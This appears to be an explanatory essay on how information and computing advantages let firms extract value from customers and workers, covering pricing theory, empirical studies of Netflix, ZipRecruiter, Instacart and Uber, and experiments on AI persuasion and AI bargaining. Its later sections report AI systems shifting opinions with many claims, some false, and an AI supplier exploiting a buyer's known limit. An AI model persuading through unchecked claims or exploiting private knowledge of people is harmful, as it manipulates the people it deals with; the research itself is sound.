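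The prosecutor also has to know how sure the judge must be before she convicts. Suppose he designs the test for a judge who requires a 50 per cent chance of guilt, but she requires 60. Each defendant the test incriminates is only 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so she convicts nobody. Robertson studies a judge who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one, and finds that the prosecutor can gain even when she minds it very much, but only if he does not underestimate how much. A mistake about the rate of guilt can be just as damaging. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors all used tests like the one above, only half of those convicted were guilty, and the true rate of guilt is 20 per cent. If their investigations revealed everything, the true rate is 40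 per cent. A test designed for a rate of 40 per cent would incriminate two-thirds of the innocent. If the true rate is 20 per cent, only about 27 per cent of the people it incriminates are guilty, and an experienced judge acquits them all.

Records about customers can help an operator sell more without its AI system making false statements. Suppose a product suits 30 per cent of customers, and a shopping assistant chooses what to ask them before truthfully reporting whether the product seems to suit them. Half the customers buy if the chance that it suits them is at least 50 per cent, and the other half require at least 75 per cent. If the operator can't tell the two groups apart, it does best to satisfy the more demanding group, and 40 per cent of all customers buy (0.3/0.75). If its records show which group each customer belongs to, it can sell to 60 per cent of the less demanding group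 and 40 per cent of the other, an average of 50 per cent.

### Planning further ahead than a buyer who learns

In these examples, one side knows more or controls what the other learns. A gap in computing power can do damage even when the side with less computing power has better information.

Advertisers who bid for space beside search results face the same kind of auction repeatedly, and many leave the bidding to software that learns from past results. Such software is commonly designed to have no regret. Regret is the gap between what a bidder earned and what she would have earned by sticking to the single best option throughout. Under a no-regret rule, the average gap per round shrinks towards zero over time. Many of the standard rules are also "mean-based", meaning they almost always pick the option with the best total so far.

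A seller can exploit even this sensible-sounding approach, as *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed. In the paper's example, a seller offers one item in each of many rounds, say 1,200. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter of them and $1 in the remaining quarter, in random order. She knows its value in each round, but the seller does not. With a fixed price, the seller can make at most 25 cents a round on average, or $300 in total. Prices of 25 cents, 50 cents and $1 all bring in that much.

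The seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges $1 for the next 600. The buyer's software keeps a separate running total for each of her three values, and goes on buying as long as the total for buying is above zero:

- When the item is worth $1 to her, she never loses by buying, so she always buys.
- When it is worth 50 cents, she gains 50 cents in each free round and loses 50 cents in each later one. Her total runs out just as the game ends, so she buys to the end.
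- When it is worth 25 cents, she gains 25 cents in each free round and then loses 75 cents in each later one. Her total runs out after round 800, and she stops.

She therefore pays $1 in every round from 601 to 800, for a total of $200. In the last 400 rounds she pays $1 about half the time, which adds another $200, so the seller takes $400 instead of $300. Braverman and colleagues proved that with a longer menu of bids, each timed to change from a good deal to a bad one at the right moment, the seller can get as close as it likes to $600, the item's entire value to her over all the rounds.

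The seller can do this without knowing anything about the buyer except what kind of rule her software follows. The same auction works no matter what values the item has for her or how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several bidders, where the seller knows only that they all use mean-based rules.

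The buyer could not have known to stop when the price went up, because she does not know the seller's plan and a run of expensive rounds could be temporary. When the item is worth 50 cents to her, she loses money until round 1,200, but when it is worth only 25 cents, she stops at round 800. She would have done better in those rounds by acting as if it were worth 25 cents. Braverman and colleagues built a rule that protects her by also comparing her results with what she would have earned by acting as though her value were lower. Against a buyer who uses it, no strategy earns the seller more than the best fixed price, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round as the game gets longer.

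The protective rule is a small change to existing rules and needs far less computing power than the seller has. Even a buyer who keeps a mean-based rule can limit the harm by never bidding more than the item is worth to her. In the example, the seller then earns $350 under the auction that Braverman and colleagues describe. With other values, however, a seller can earn many times what a fixed price would bring, even from a buyer who never overbids.

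A company with a great deal of data and a short-sighted rule for using it can do worse than one that leaves some of the data unused. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) models a seller that uses its own no-regret rule to decide whether to personalise prices. The seller ends up personalising in most of the rounds in which buyers are truthful, and this lowers its average gains.

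### When better computing gains nothing

In some games, a simple strategy holds up against any amount of computing power. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random, with equal probability, will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third. This is true even if her opponent has a data centre and knows her strategy.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one side wins, the other loses. By the minimax theorem, every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result, called the value of the game, against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. An opponent with more computing power can gain only from a player who departs from it, as people do because they are poor at being random. At a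 dollar a round, someone who plays rock 40 per cent of the time and the other moves 30 per cent each will lose an average of ten cents a round to an opponent who notices and always plays paper.

The guarantee protects her against an opponent who calculates better, but not against one who has better information. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent with a fast enough camera could see her hand forming and win every round. Randomizing would not help, because that is a different game with a much worse value for her. The guarantee also requires that she be able to find and play the safe strategy. A die is enough for that in rock-paper-scissors, but in chess the side with more computing power will usually come closer to perfect play and benefit from the other side's mistakes.

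Most dealings between companies and customers are not zero-sum, since both can gain from a sale. The customer is still guaranteed whatever she would get by walking away. In the pricing example she would get nothing, so a seller who knows exactly the most she will pay can charge that price and leave her with no gain. A better alternative elsewhere raises her guarantee without her having to calculate anything.

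### Customers who expect to be tracked

A shopper who knows that her purchases will affect her later prices has a reason to hold back from buying. Acquisti and Varian (2001), in *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History*, worked out how this affects a seller that records who bought what. Suppose half the customers value a product at $10 and half at $6, and each can buy one now and another later. If the seller always charges $10, half of them buy twice, and revenue averages $10 per customer. If it always charges $6, everyone buys twice, and the average rises to $12.

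Tracking works well on customers who do not expect it. The seller first offers everyone a price of $10. It then offers $10 again to those who bought and $6 to those who did not. Half the customers pay $20 in total and half pay $6, so the average payment per customer rises to $13.

Once customers understand the scheme, someone who values the product at $10 can refuse the first offer, buy later at $6, and keep $4. To persuade her to buy twice, the seller has to leave her at least $4, so she will pay no more than $16 in total. The seller's average revenue is then $11, less than it would earn by charging everyone $6 and keeping no records. Whatever the numbers, the revenue from tracking informed customers is exactly halfway between the revenues from the two constant prices, so it can never beat the better one.

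Acquisti and Varian's result depends on how many customers understand the scheme. With these numbers, tracking is profitable only if more than six in seven do not. But a customer who understands it also needs some way to hide her history, such as deleting cookies or paying anonymously. If that is too much trouble, she will behave like someone who doesn't know about the scheme. Tracking can also be profitable when it makes the next purchase more valuable, especially to customers who already value the product most. One-click ordering is worth more to a frequent shopper than to an occasional one, so the seller can charge the frequent shopper for it without driving her away.

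*Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) considers a seller that can sell its customer list to a second seller, whose product tends to appeal to the same people. If customers suspect nothing, the first seller may charge a high price partly to identify those willing to pay it, since they are promising targets for the second seller. If customers expect the list to be sold, some who would otherwise have paid the high price refuse. Enough of them refuse that the list becomes useless to the second seller and its price falls to zero. The first seller then loses sales and earns nothing from the list, so it would prefer to promise publicly never to sell it.

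A credible promise of privacy does not always help customers. Without one, they may hold back from buying, which sometimes forces the first seller to cut its price. Taylor finds that for some combinations of values, the customers who most want the product are better off when the seller is free to sell its customer list.

The promise also has to be believable. Taylor gives the example of Toysmart.com, an online toy shop that told customers it would never share their information with a third party. When it went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors considered the customer list one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the FTC stopped its sale. A company that sells many products finds it even harder to make a believable promise that its departments will not share customer data with each other, because customers cannot see inside the company.

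### Foreknowledge and insurance

Knowing something early can be very profitable for one person but worth nothing to the group as a whole. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who will each have 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. They can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit if the year is good costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit if it is bad costs 0.5.

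One person secretly learns that the year will be good. He sells his 80 bad-year claims, which he knows are worthless, for 40 units of corn and spends the proceeds on 133 more good-year claims. He will now have 333 units next year instead of 200, and the extra corn comes from people who did not know what they were selling. If everybody had received the news at once, prices would have moved immediately and each person would still have ended up with 200 units. Because the news would not have created any more corn, the community should pay nothing for the forecast, although each member would pay a good deal to be the only one who had it. Hirshleifer adds that public foreknowledge does become useful once people can act on it, for instance by investing in the right kind of production.

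Knowing the future can also destroy trade that would have helped both sides. Suppose two farmers know that a flood will ruin one of their harvests, with equal chances for each, and that the other harvest will be 100 sacks. Before they know whose will be ruined, they will agree to share, which guarantees each of them 50 sacks. If a forecast first reveals whose field will flood, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but without the agreement, each farmer faces an even gamble between 100 sacks and none. If a farmer's well-being rises with the square root of his harvest, that gamble is worth the same to him as a guaranteed 25 sacks, half of what sharing would have given him. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

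The forecast may still be worth having if the unlucky farmer can build a flood bank in time. *The Two Faces of Information* models an economy in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but also removes risks that they could have shared with others. Under some conditions the second effect is larger, and precise information leaves people worse off even when it is free.

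An insurer that could foresee every claim would face a similar problem. It would want to cover only people who would never claim. Once customers realised this, they would take an offer of cover as a sign that they did not need it, and few would buy. This is the reverse of Akerlof's insurance problem, because the insurer now knows more than its customers. It might do better if it could prove that it had not looked at its forecasts.

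### What to look for in the evidence

In the first table of the pricing model, profit rises in every row while consumer surplus rises and then falls, so higher profits from personalised prices do not show that customers lost. An investigator also needs to know what different people paid and who went without the product.

Several of these advantages depend on repeated dealings or grow with them. A seller that tracks its customers needs at least two purchases, and the one that exploits a learning rule needs a long series. If customers lose from this, those with a long history should lose more than those with none, and anyone who can start again under a new account should see different offers.

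Having no alternative matters even in a single purchase. A seller with complete information about shoppers can take the whole surplus when it has no rival, but a corner shop selling at 50 cents was enough to restore the surplus shoppers had kept when the seller knew nothing. The most informative comparison is therefore between similar customers of the same company, some with a good alternative nearby and some without.

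The buyer in the 1,200 rounds loses because she cannot see the price rise coming. If the seller had published its price schedule, she could have taken the free items and left. Braverman and colleagues point to search advertising, where search engines generally do not publish how they set their reserve prices, the lowest bids they will accept. A new company that bids for its own name may be the only bidder, yet it still faces a minimum price that the search engine can adjust based on its past bids. The company takes part in the same auction many times a day, and it cannot buy that place on the page from anyone else.

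## Do companies take more from people when they know more about them?

The clearest evidence that personal data can raise a company's profits comes from an experiment on business customers and a simulation of Netflix as it was in 2006. There is much less evidence that shops already use personal data to charge individuals more. When investigators compared what Instacart charged different shoppers in 2025, they found many differences but could not link them to anything about the shoppers.

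### What pricing software can do

The six intermediaries in the FTC's study included Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey. FTC (2025) staff found that some of their tools only set prices for a group of stores, using total sales of goods such as eggs. Others build a profile of each shopper and use it to decide which discounts she gets or which products she sees first. A shop can treat two people differently this way without changing any listed price. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to people who rarely buy, but not to regular customers, who would probably buy anyway. In another, a new parent sees the more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the page.

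Several of the firms claimed that their tools raise a client's revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed that they raise margins by 1 to 4 per cent. These figures come from the companies that sell the tools. They also cover automated pricing in general, so they don't measure how much of any gain comes from personal data. Some of the firms disputed that their tools set individual prices.

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, announced that retailers "frequently" use personal information to set tailored prices. Her claim goes further than the staff paper, which describes what the tools can do but not how often retailers use them to do this. Two of the five commissioners voted against releasing the paper. One of them, Ferguson (2025), complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the majority had rushed out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents.

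### A simulation of Netflix

In 2006, Netflix mailed DVDs to its subscribers and charged nearly everyone on the same plan the same price. *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (Shiller, 2016) estimated how much more Netflix could have earned by basing each household's price on its web browsing.

Shiller used a market-research panel that recorded the website visits of 61,312 computer users, along with details such as age and income. For most of them, the data did not show whether they subscribed to Netflix, so he counted anyone who averaged more than two pages per visit to its site as a subscriber. A statistical model then estimated each household's chance of subscribing from its visits to 4,788 other websites. Frequent visitors to Amazon and Wikipedia, for example, were more likely to subscribe. He checked the model on 5,000 users he had kept out of the first stage, so that chance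 patterns would not inflate the result.

A household that is very likely to subscribe at the current price would probably pay more, but Shiller could not estimate how much more from the model alone, because Netflix's prices did not vary. He therefore assumed that Netflix had already chosen the most profitable markup over its costs. This let him estimate roughly how many customers Netflix would lose by charging more, and then calculate the most profitable price for each household.

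Shiller (2020) found that using browsing histories to set prices would have raised profit by 12.99 per cent, and using demographics alone by 0.25 per cent. In the 2016 version of the paper, the gains were 14.55 and 0.30 per cent. The median household in that version would have paid about 4 per cent less than before, but one in a hundred would have paid at least 17 per cent more, and one in a thousand at least 41 per cent more. Total consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.79 per cent.

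The increase in profit looks large partly because Netflix's profit was small. The company earned about $65 million on revenue of $997 million, so a gain of 14.55 per cent comes to about $9.5 million, or 1 per cent of revenue. Netflix could have raised its profit by 8.87 per cent by setting better prices for its different plans, without knowing anything about individual customers.

Shiller only simulated his prices, and no household was offered one. His result was about the same when he assumed that Netflix's best prices were double the real ones, but the simulation leaves out how customers would have reacted to finding out that prices were personalised. In a survey he cites, 91 per cent of respondents thought personalised pricing unfair. Netflix's customers would have found it hard to avoid, because they would have had to change their habits across thousands of websites. The informed customers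 in Acquisti and Varian's model can protect themselves by refusing one offer.

### An experiment with real prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) tested personalised prices on customers of ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that had been charging businesses $99 a month. In the first experiment, ZipRecruiter quoted new customers random prices, and the researchers used the responses to estimate how price sensitivity varied with characteristics such as a firm's size. In the second, they tested prices based on these estimates on a new group of customers and confirmed the predicted increase in profit.

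The best single price was $327, which raised expected profit by 55 per cent. Personalised prices raised it by a further 19 per cent. Over 60 per cent of customers did better with personalised prices than at $327, and these tended to be the smaller firms. Customers as a group were worse off, because the rest lost more than the majority gained.

But nobody had been paying $327, the most profitable single price. A firm quoted $250 would pay $77 less than that, but $151 more than the $99 it would have paid the year before. Most of the extra profit came from learning about customers as a group, which doesn't require a file on each one. Shortly after the first experiment, ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249.

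Giving the company less data did not reliably protect its customers. Dubé and Misra simulated prices based on fewer characteristics, and in several cases customers lost more than when the company used all its data. This agrees with the pricing model in which consumer surplus rises and falls as the seller sorts buyers more finely.

A study of ride-hailing suggests a similar result, though it modelled riders' behaviour rather than testing personalised prices. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, 62.5 per cent of riders would be better off with personalised prices than with uniform ones, and riders would complete more trips. People willing to pay more for a shorter wait would be worse off. As with ZipRecruiter, the comparison makes personalised pricing look better, because the uniform prices are those of a platform using its market power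 and are higher than the lowest bids riders now get from drivers.

| | Netflix | ZipRecruiter | Ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Simulation | Field experiments and a model | Model |
| Compared with | Prices based on a standard markup | A single price of $327 | Uniform prices set by the platform |
| Customers who gain | At least 75% | Over 60% | 62.5% |
| Total consumer surplus | Down 1.79% | Down | Down 2–3% |
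| Company's profit | Up 14.55% | Up 19% | Up about 8% |

### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two campaigning organisations investigated Instacart by asking 437 volunteers to fill online baskets with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store at the same time and send in screenshots. They ran five tests, at three Safeway and two Target stores. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) analyses the 193 submissions that were complete and correct.

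Seventy-four per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Differences across a whole basket were smaller, at about 7 per cent, because a shopper who saw a high price for one item could see a low price for another.

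The investigators then checked whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart could explain who saw which prices, and none did. This agrees with Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the tests averaged fewer than 40 usable submissions each and the investigators had no record of past use for the Safeway shoppers. They also could not check the prices against everything Instacart knew about its customers. Instacart did say that brands advertising on its platform may use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

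Companies can still learn from random prices. ZipRecruiter also began with them, and used the responses to work out what each kind of customer would pay. Instacart's chief executive told investors in 2024 that its pricing software helped show which product categories customers were more sensitive to price in. A shop can use that knowledge about products, such as eggs and crackers, to raise prices for everyone. The same test could also show which shoppers buy despite a higher price, but the investigation found no sign that Instacart used it for that.

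Some shoppers also saw different discounts even when the final price was the same. Everyone at one Seattle Safeway could buy a box of crackers for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93 for some shoppers and $6.69 for others. Nobody paid more as a result, but a shopper who thought she was saving $2.70 might have been more willing to buy.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7 per cent of Instacart's figure for a family's yearly grocery spending ($17,424). The gap between two families would be that large only if one saw the highest prices every week and the other always saw the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random for each short test, most families would see both high and low prices, and the differences between families would largely cancel out over a year. Instacart stopped the tests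 in December 2025 (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

### The lowest wage a worker will accept

An employer who knows the least a worker will accept is like a seller who knows the most a customer will pay. Suppose an hour of driving is worth £20 to a company, and four drivers would do it for at least £8, £10, £12 and £17. If the company has to pay everyone the same, it makes the most by offering £12. Three drivers accept, the company keeps £24, and the two with the lowest minimums get a total of £6 more than they would have accepted. If the company knows each driver's minimum, it can pay exactly that. All four then work and the company keeps £33, but none of the drivers is better off than if they hadn't worked.

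A wrong guess about what the other person will accept can cost an employer less than it costs a seller. A shop that asks for too much loses the sale, but a ride-hailing company that offers too little can pass the trip to the next driver and learn something about the first from the refusal. This works best when many drivers are waiting for work. The drivers bear most of the cost of waiting, since the company pays them only for trips and for driving to the pick-up.

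### Uber drivers in the UK

Uber changed how it pays British drivers in 2023. Before then, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber kept a fixed 25 per cent. Under the new system, which Uber calls dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip, partly for reasons Uber does not disclose. Drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid, and Uber bars them from asking.

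Data-protection law gave the drivers a way around this, because it entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analysed the records of 258 drivers in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, working with Worker Info Exchange, which represents gig workers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, which is how an employment tribunal defined working time. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on a trip or on the way to one, and by that definition pay fell much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

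The difference between the two results comes from unpaid waiting. The figures imply that drivers spent about 60 per cent of their logged-in time on paid work before the change and 53 per cent after it. Longer waits therefore account for about four-fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Dynamic pricing may have contributed to the longer waits, but so would an influx of new drivers, which some drivers blamed.

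Uber's share of the fare still averaged 25 per cent, as the company had claimed, but it now varied widely from trip to trip. Uber kept more than half of some fares, and on other trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Its share was higher on expensive trips, where drivers earned less per minute. For each hour of driving, Uber kept £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 and £11.70 in 2023 and 2024, a rise of 38 per cent. The paper does not describe these sums as adjusted for inflation, which was high between the two periods, so the real increase may be smaller.

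Of the 114 drivers with records from both before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Drivers who joined later earned more than those who stayed. A company would produce this pattern if it spent more on attracting newcomers than on people it expected to keep. But newcomers may have chosen better hours, and among the 114, years of experience did not predict who earned more or less after the change.

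None of this shows that Uber pays a driver less because it has learned that he will accept less. Its chief executive did tell investors that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. But two of the study's results count against a strong version of the idea that Uber pays willing drivers less. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more of the trips Uber offered them, whereas a system that exploited willing drivers should have left them worse off. Pay also depended mostly on the trip. A model trained on 2023 data, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, explained 89 per cent of the variation in pay in 2024. A small difference in pay based on the driver could still add up over a year if it applied to every trip.

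Drivers clearly lost the value of their experience. A model trained on 2022 data predicted 2023 pay far worse than assuming the average for every trip. The success of the later model suggests that drivers could eventually learn the new pattern, though a single driver has only his own trips to learn from.

The 258 drivers, out of about 100,000 in the UK, volunteered their data, and those with complaints may have been more likely to take part. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so Binns and colleagues do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that the company disputes the research. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, cites the study as the most comprehensive UK evidence and says that dynamic pay continually tests what rates workers will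 accept. Such a system could plausibly work that way, but the study measured pay and waiting times and did not look for this kind of testing.

### Who gets the discounts

The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personalised prices mainly help people on tight budgets. It gives the example of a single mother who lives in a poorer area, has not bought protein for two weeks, and responds to discounts of 25 per cent but not 10. A shop that knows this can offer her a discount large enough to make her buy, without cutting the price for everyone.

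The studies of Netflix, ZipRecruiter and ride-hailing support part of this. In all three, most customers did better than they would have under a uniform price, and at ZipRecruiter smaller firms were more likely to get the lower prices. Dubé and Misra point out that if a dollar matters more to a small firm than to a large one, customers could be better off overall even though their total surplus falls.

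When companies compete, knowing more about their customers could lead them to charge less. Suppose two shops stand at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long, with customers spread evenly along it. Everyone wants one item, which costs the shops nothing, and each customer would pay $1 to avoid walking a kilometre. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both will charge $1. If both shops instead know where everyone lives and can charge each customer a different price, the farther shop will cut its price almost to zero to win a customer, so the nearer one can charge only for the walk it saves her. Someone next door to a shop still pays $1, but someone 250 metres away pays 50 cents and someone in the middle pays almost nothing. The average price falls to 50 cents, and both shops' profits halve.

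The result is different if only one shop has the data. Suppose its rival has to post a single price first, and its best choice is 50 cents. The informed shop can then charge its closest neighbours up to $1.50, and a quarter of all customers pay more than when neither shop had data. The informed shop earns an eighth more than before, while its rival loses three-quarters of its profit. Customers still pay less on average because the rival had to cut its price. Without a rival, there is no competition to hold the informed shop's prices down. Shiller cites theoretical work in which companies that all personalise their prices can end up with lower profits, but his own simulation, like the other two studies, covers a single company's prices.

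The argument that personalised prices widen sales is weakest for essential goods. A discount can bring in people who would otherwise have gone without cereal or a recruitment service. But nearly everyone who needs insulin and can get it already buys it, so personalised prices would mostly change how much each patient pays. Poor people are also not always sensitive to price. A poor parent with no car and one shop nearby may buy infant formula at almost any price, and a pricing system would then identify her as someone to charge more. The single mother in the trade association's example gets a discount because she might not buy. If she bought protein every week, she would look more like the regular customers whom the FTC's hypothetical pharmacy leaves out of its promotion.

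In one of Shiller's simulations, Netflix could charge any household less than its standard markup but never more. Nobody was worse off, and profit still rose by 3.69 per cent, compared with 14.55 per cent when Netflix could also charge more. About three-quarters of the larger gain therefore depended on raising some people's prices.

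## Do AI systems use what they know to persuade and bargain better than people?

A shop with data about a customer can change her price without talking to her, but it can also have an AI system talk to her. In experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds more than expert human persuaders did, mainly because they produced more information in the same time. Knowledge of the particular person seems to have mattered less. In bargaining, people with stronger AI models often got better prices, but models that learned about the other side's weaknesses did not reliably benefit from them.

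### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI system or a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

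The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the policies they expected to argue best. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and the chance of a £1,000 prize. Another 87 persuaders had done best in a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. There were also canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, half of whom had held at least 10,000 or so conversations. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade by providing information.

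| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These group averages could hide a few people who persuade as well as the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best persuader's effect was four points below the AI average.

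The fourth experiment used real money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

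### Speed and volume

The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and pace.

The researchers also brought back 43 of the debaters for coaching. In two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. But the slowed AI did no better than the coached debaters, whereas the AI at full speed beat them by about four points.

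Most of the AI's lead therefore came from computation, meaning its ability to write a long, relevant answer almost at once. General knowledge must have helped too, since the slowed AI did as well as people who had spent about 16 paid hours researching policies they had chosen themselves. The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and groups that made more claims may have differed in other ways. Human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than colleagues who relied on information, and the AI led them by six points.

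The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows how the prosecutor's evidence came about and allows for it, but these participants lacked that protection. Some of the AI models were, however, more accurate on average than the human persuaders.

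### What personal details add

Persuaders and participants in these experiments were strangers, so the AI's advantage did not depend on having personal information about each participant. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier and larger study led by Hackenburg, similarly found that packing a conversation with factual claims increased persuasion more than tailoring it to the listener did, but also reduced accuracy. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi and co-authors, found that GPT-4 did better in debates when it had personal details about its opponent.

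The two results may be compatible, because personal data helps a persuader choose which arguments to make, and choosing well matters less to a persuader who can make dozens. Suppose there are 40 arguments for a policy, and any one person would find four of them convincing. A persuader who makes 12 at random will include 1.2 of the convincing ones on average, and one who makes 37 will include 3.7. If both know which four will work, both can use all four. Knowing this adds 2.8 convincing arguments for the persuader who makes 12, but only 0.3 for the one who makes 37.

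Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims could be more persuasive. The listener may be more likely to meet the arguments she is most open to, each claim may add a little persuasion of its own, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the last one is right, knowledge about the listener would add little, however fast the AI system worked.

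A retailer or a chatbot company may also hold far more than a few personal details. Ten years of purchases might reveal that a customer gives in when she is tired, which her age and politics would not. Neither of the 2025 results settles how much a system could do with such records.

A system can also learn about a person by asking questions. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Claude then ranked ten books for each person, and its ranking agreed with the person's own on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it still leaves most of a person's taste unknown, even when the person wants the system to understand them.

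### What a long memory could add

An assistant that keeps its old conversations can draw on them in new ones. Dorri and Zwick describe a company's advantage in terms of how lasting, accurate, searchable and connected its records are, and they name four mechanisms that could turn such memory into power. One is strategic memory deployment, in which the company brings up the parts of a shared history that suit it. A subscription service might remind a customer that she praised it in March and leave out her complaint in May.

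Another is narrative control, where whoever holds the record becomes the authority on what happened. In Dorri and Zwick's example, a financial assistant reminds a user that last year she said she regretted her impulsive purchases in January, and suggests returning to a budgeting rule. The reminder may well help her, but she probably cannot remember her exact words, or whether she also called one of those purchases the best thing she bought all year.

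Dependence asymmetry exists when a user needs a company's records to reconstruct their dealings but the company does not need her memory. Vulnerability accumulation is the gradual build-up of information that somebody could use against her. She might mention a debt one week and a divorce a few months later, and neither remark would seem very revealing at the time.

People have usually had some protection from this because both sides forget. Friends forget old quarrels and can't quote each other word for word ten years later. Dorri and Zwick argue that an AI assistant's memory can change how people behave even if the company never misuses it, because people who expect a permanent record may censor themselves. They predict stronger effects in long relationships and in matters such as health and money, and weaker effects where users can see and delete what the system has kept.

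Researchers could test these predictions by repeating the persuasion experiments over several months and giving the AI a participant's earlier conversations in only half of the cases. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects they found or add to them. They also point out that text messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships, such as those between friends or between doctor and patient. An assistant that remembers years of someone's life might gain some of that influence, which a stranger in a 14-minute chat does not have.

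### When the seller knows the buyer is desperate

Bargaining makes it easier to see what information is worth, because the two sides are dividing a sum of money. In an experiment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, one AI agent plays a supplier whose product costs $40 to make, and another plays a purchaser who will pay at most $120. Any price in between leaves both better off and determines how they split the $80 difference. They have ten rounds to agree, and the supplier makes the first offer in each.

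The researchers varied what the supplier knew about the purchaser. In the control version, it knew only its own cost. In others, it also had either a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry or firm information that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier. In the most unequal version, it also knew the purchaser's $120 limit. A parallel set of negotiations used a cost of $70 and a limit of $150, which again left $80 to divide.

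The supplier did best when it knew the purchaser's limit. It took 56 per cent of the $80 gain in the first set and 68 per cent in the parallel one, at prices of about $85 and $124. An even split would have given prices of $80 and $110. Unlike the shoppers in the simple pricing model, these purchasers could haggle. They did not know that the supplier had seen their limit, but even in the worst case they kept 32 per cent of the gain.

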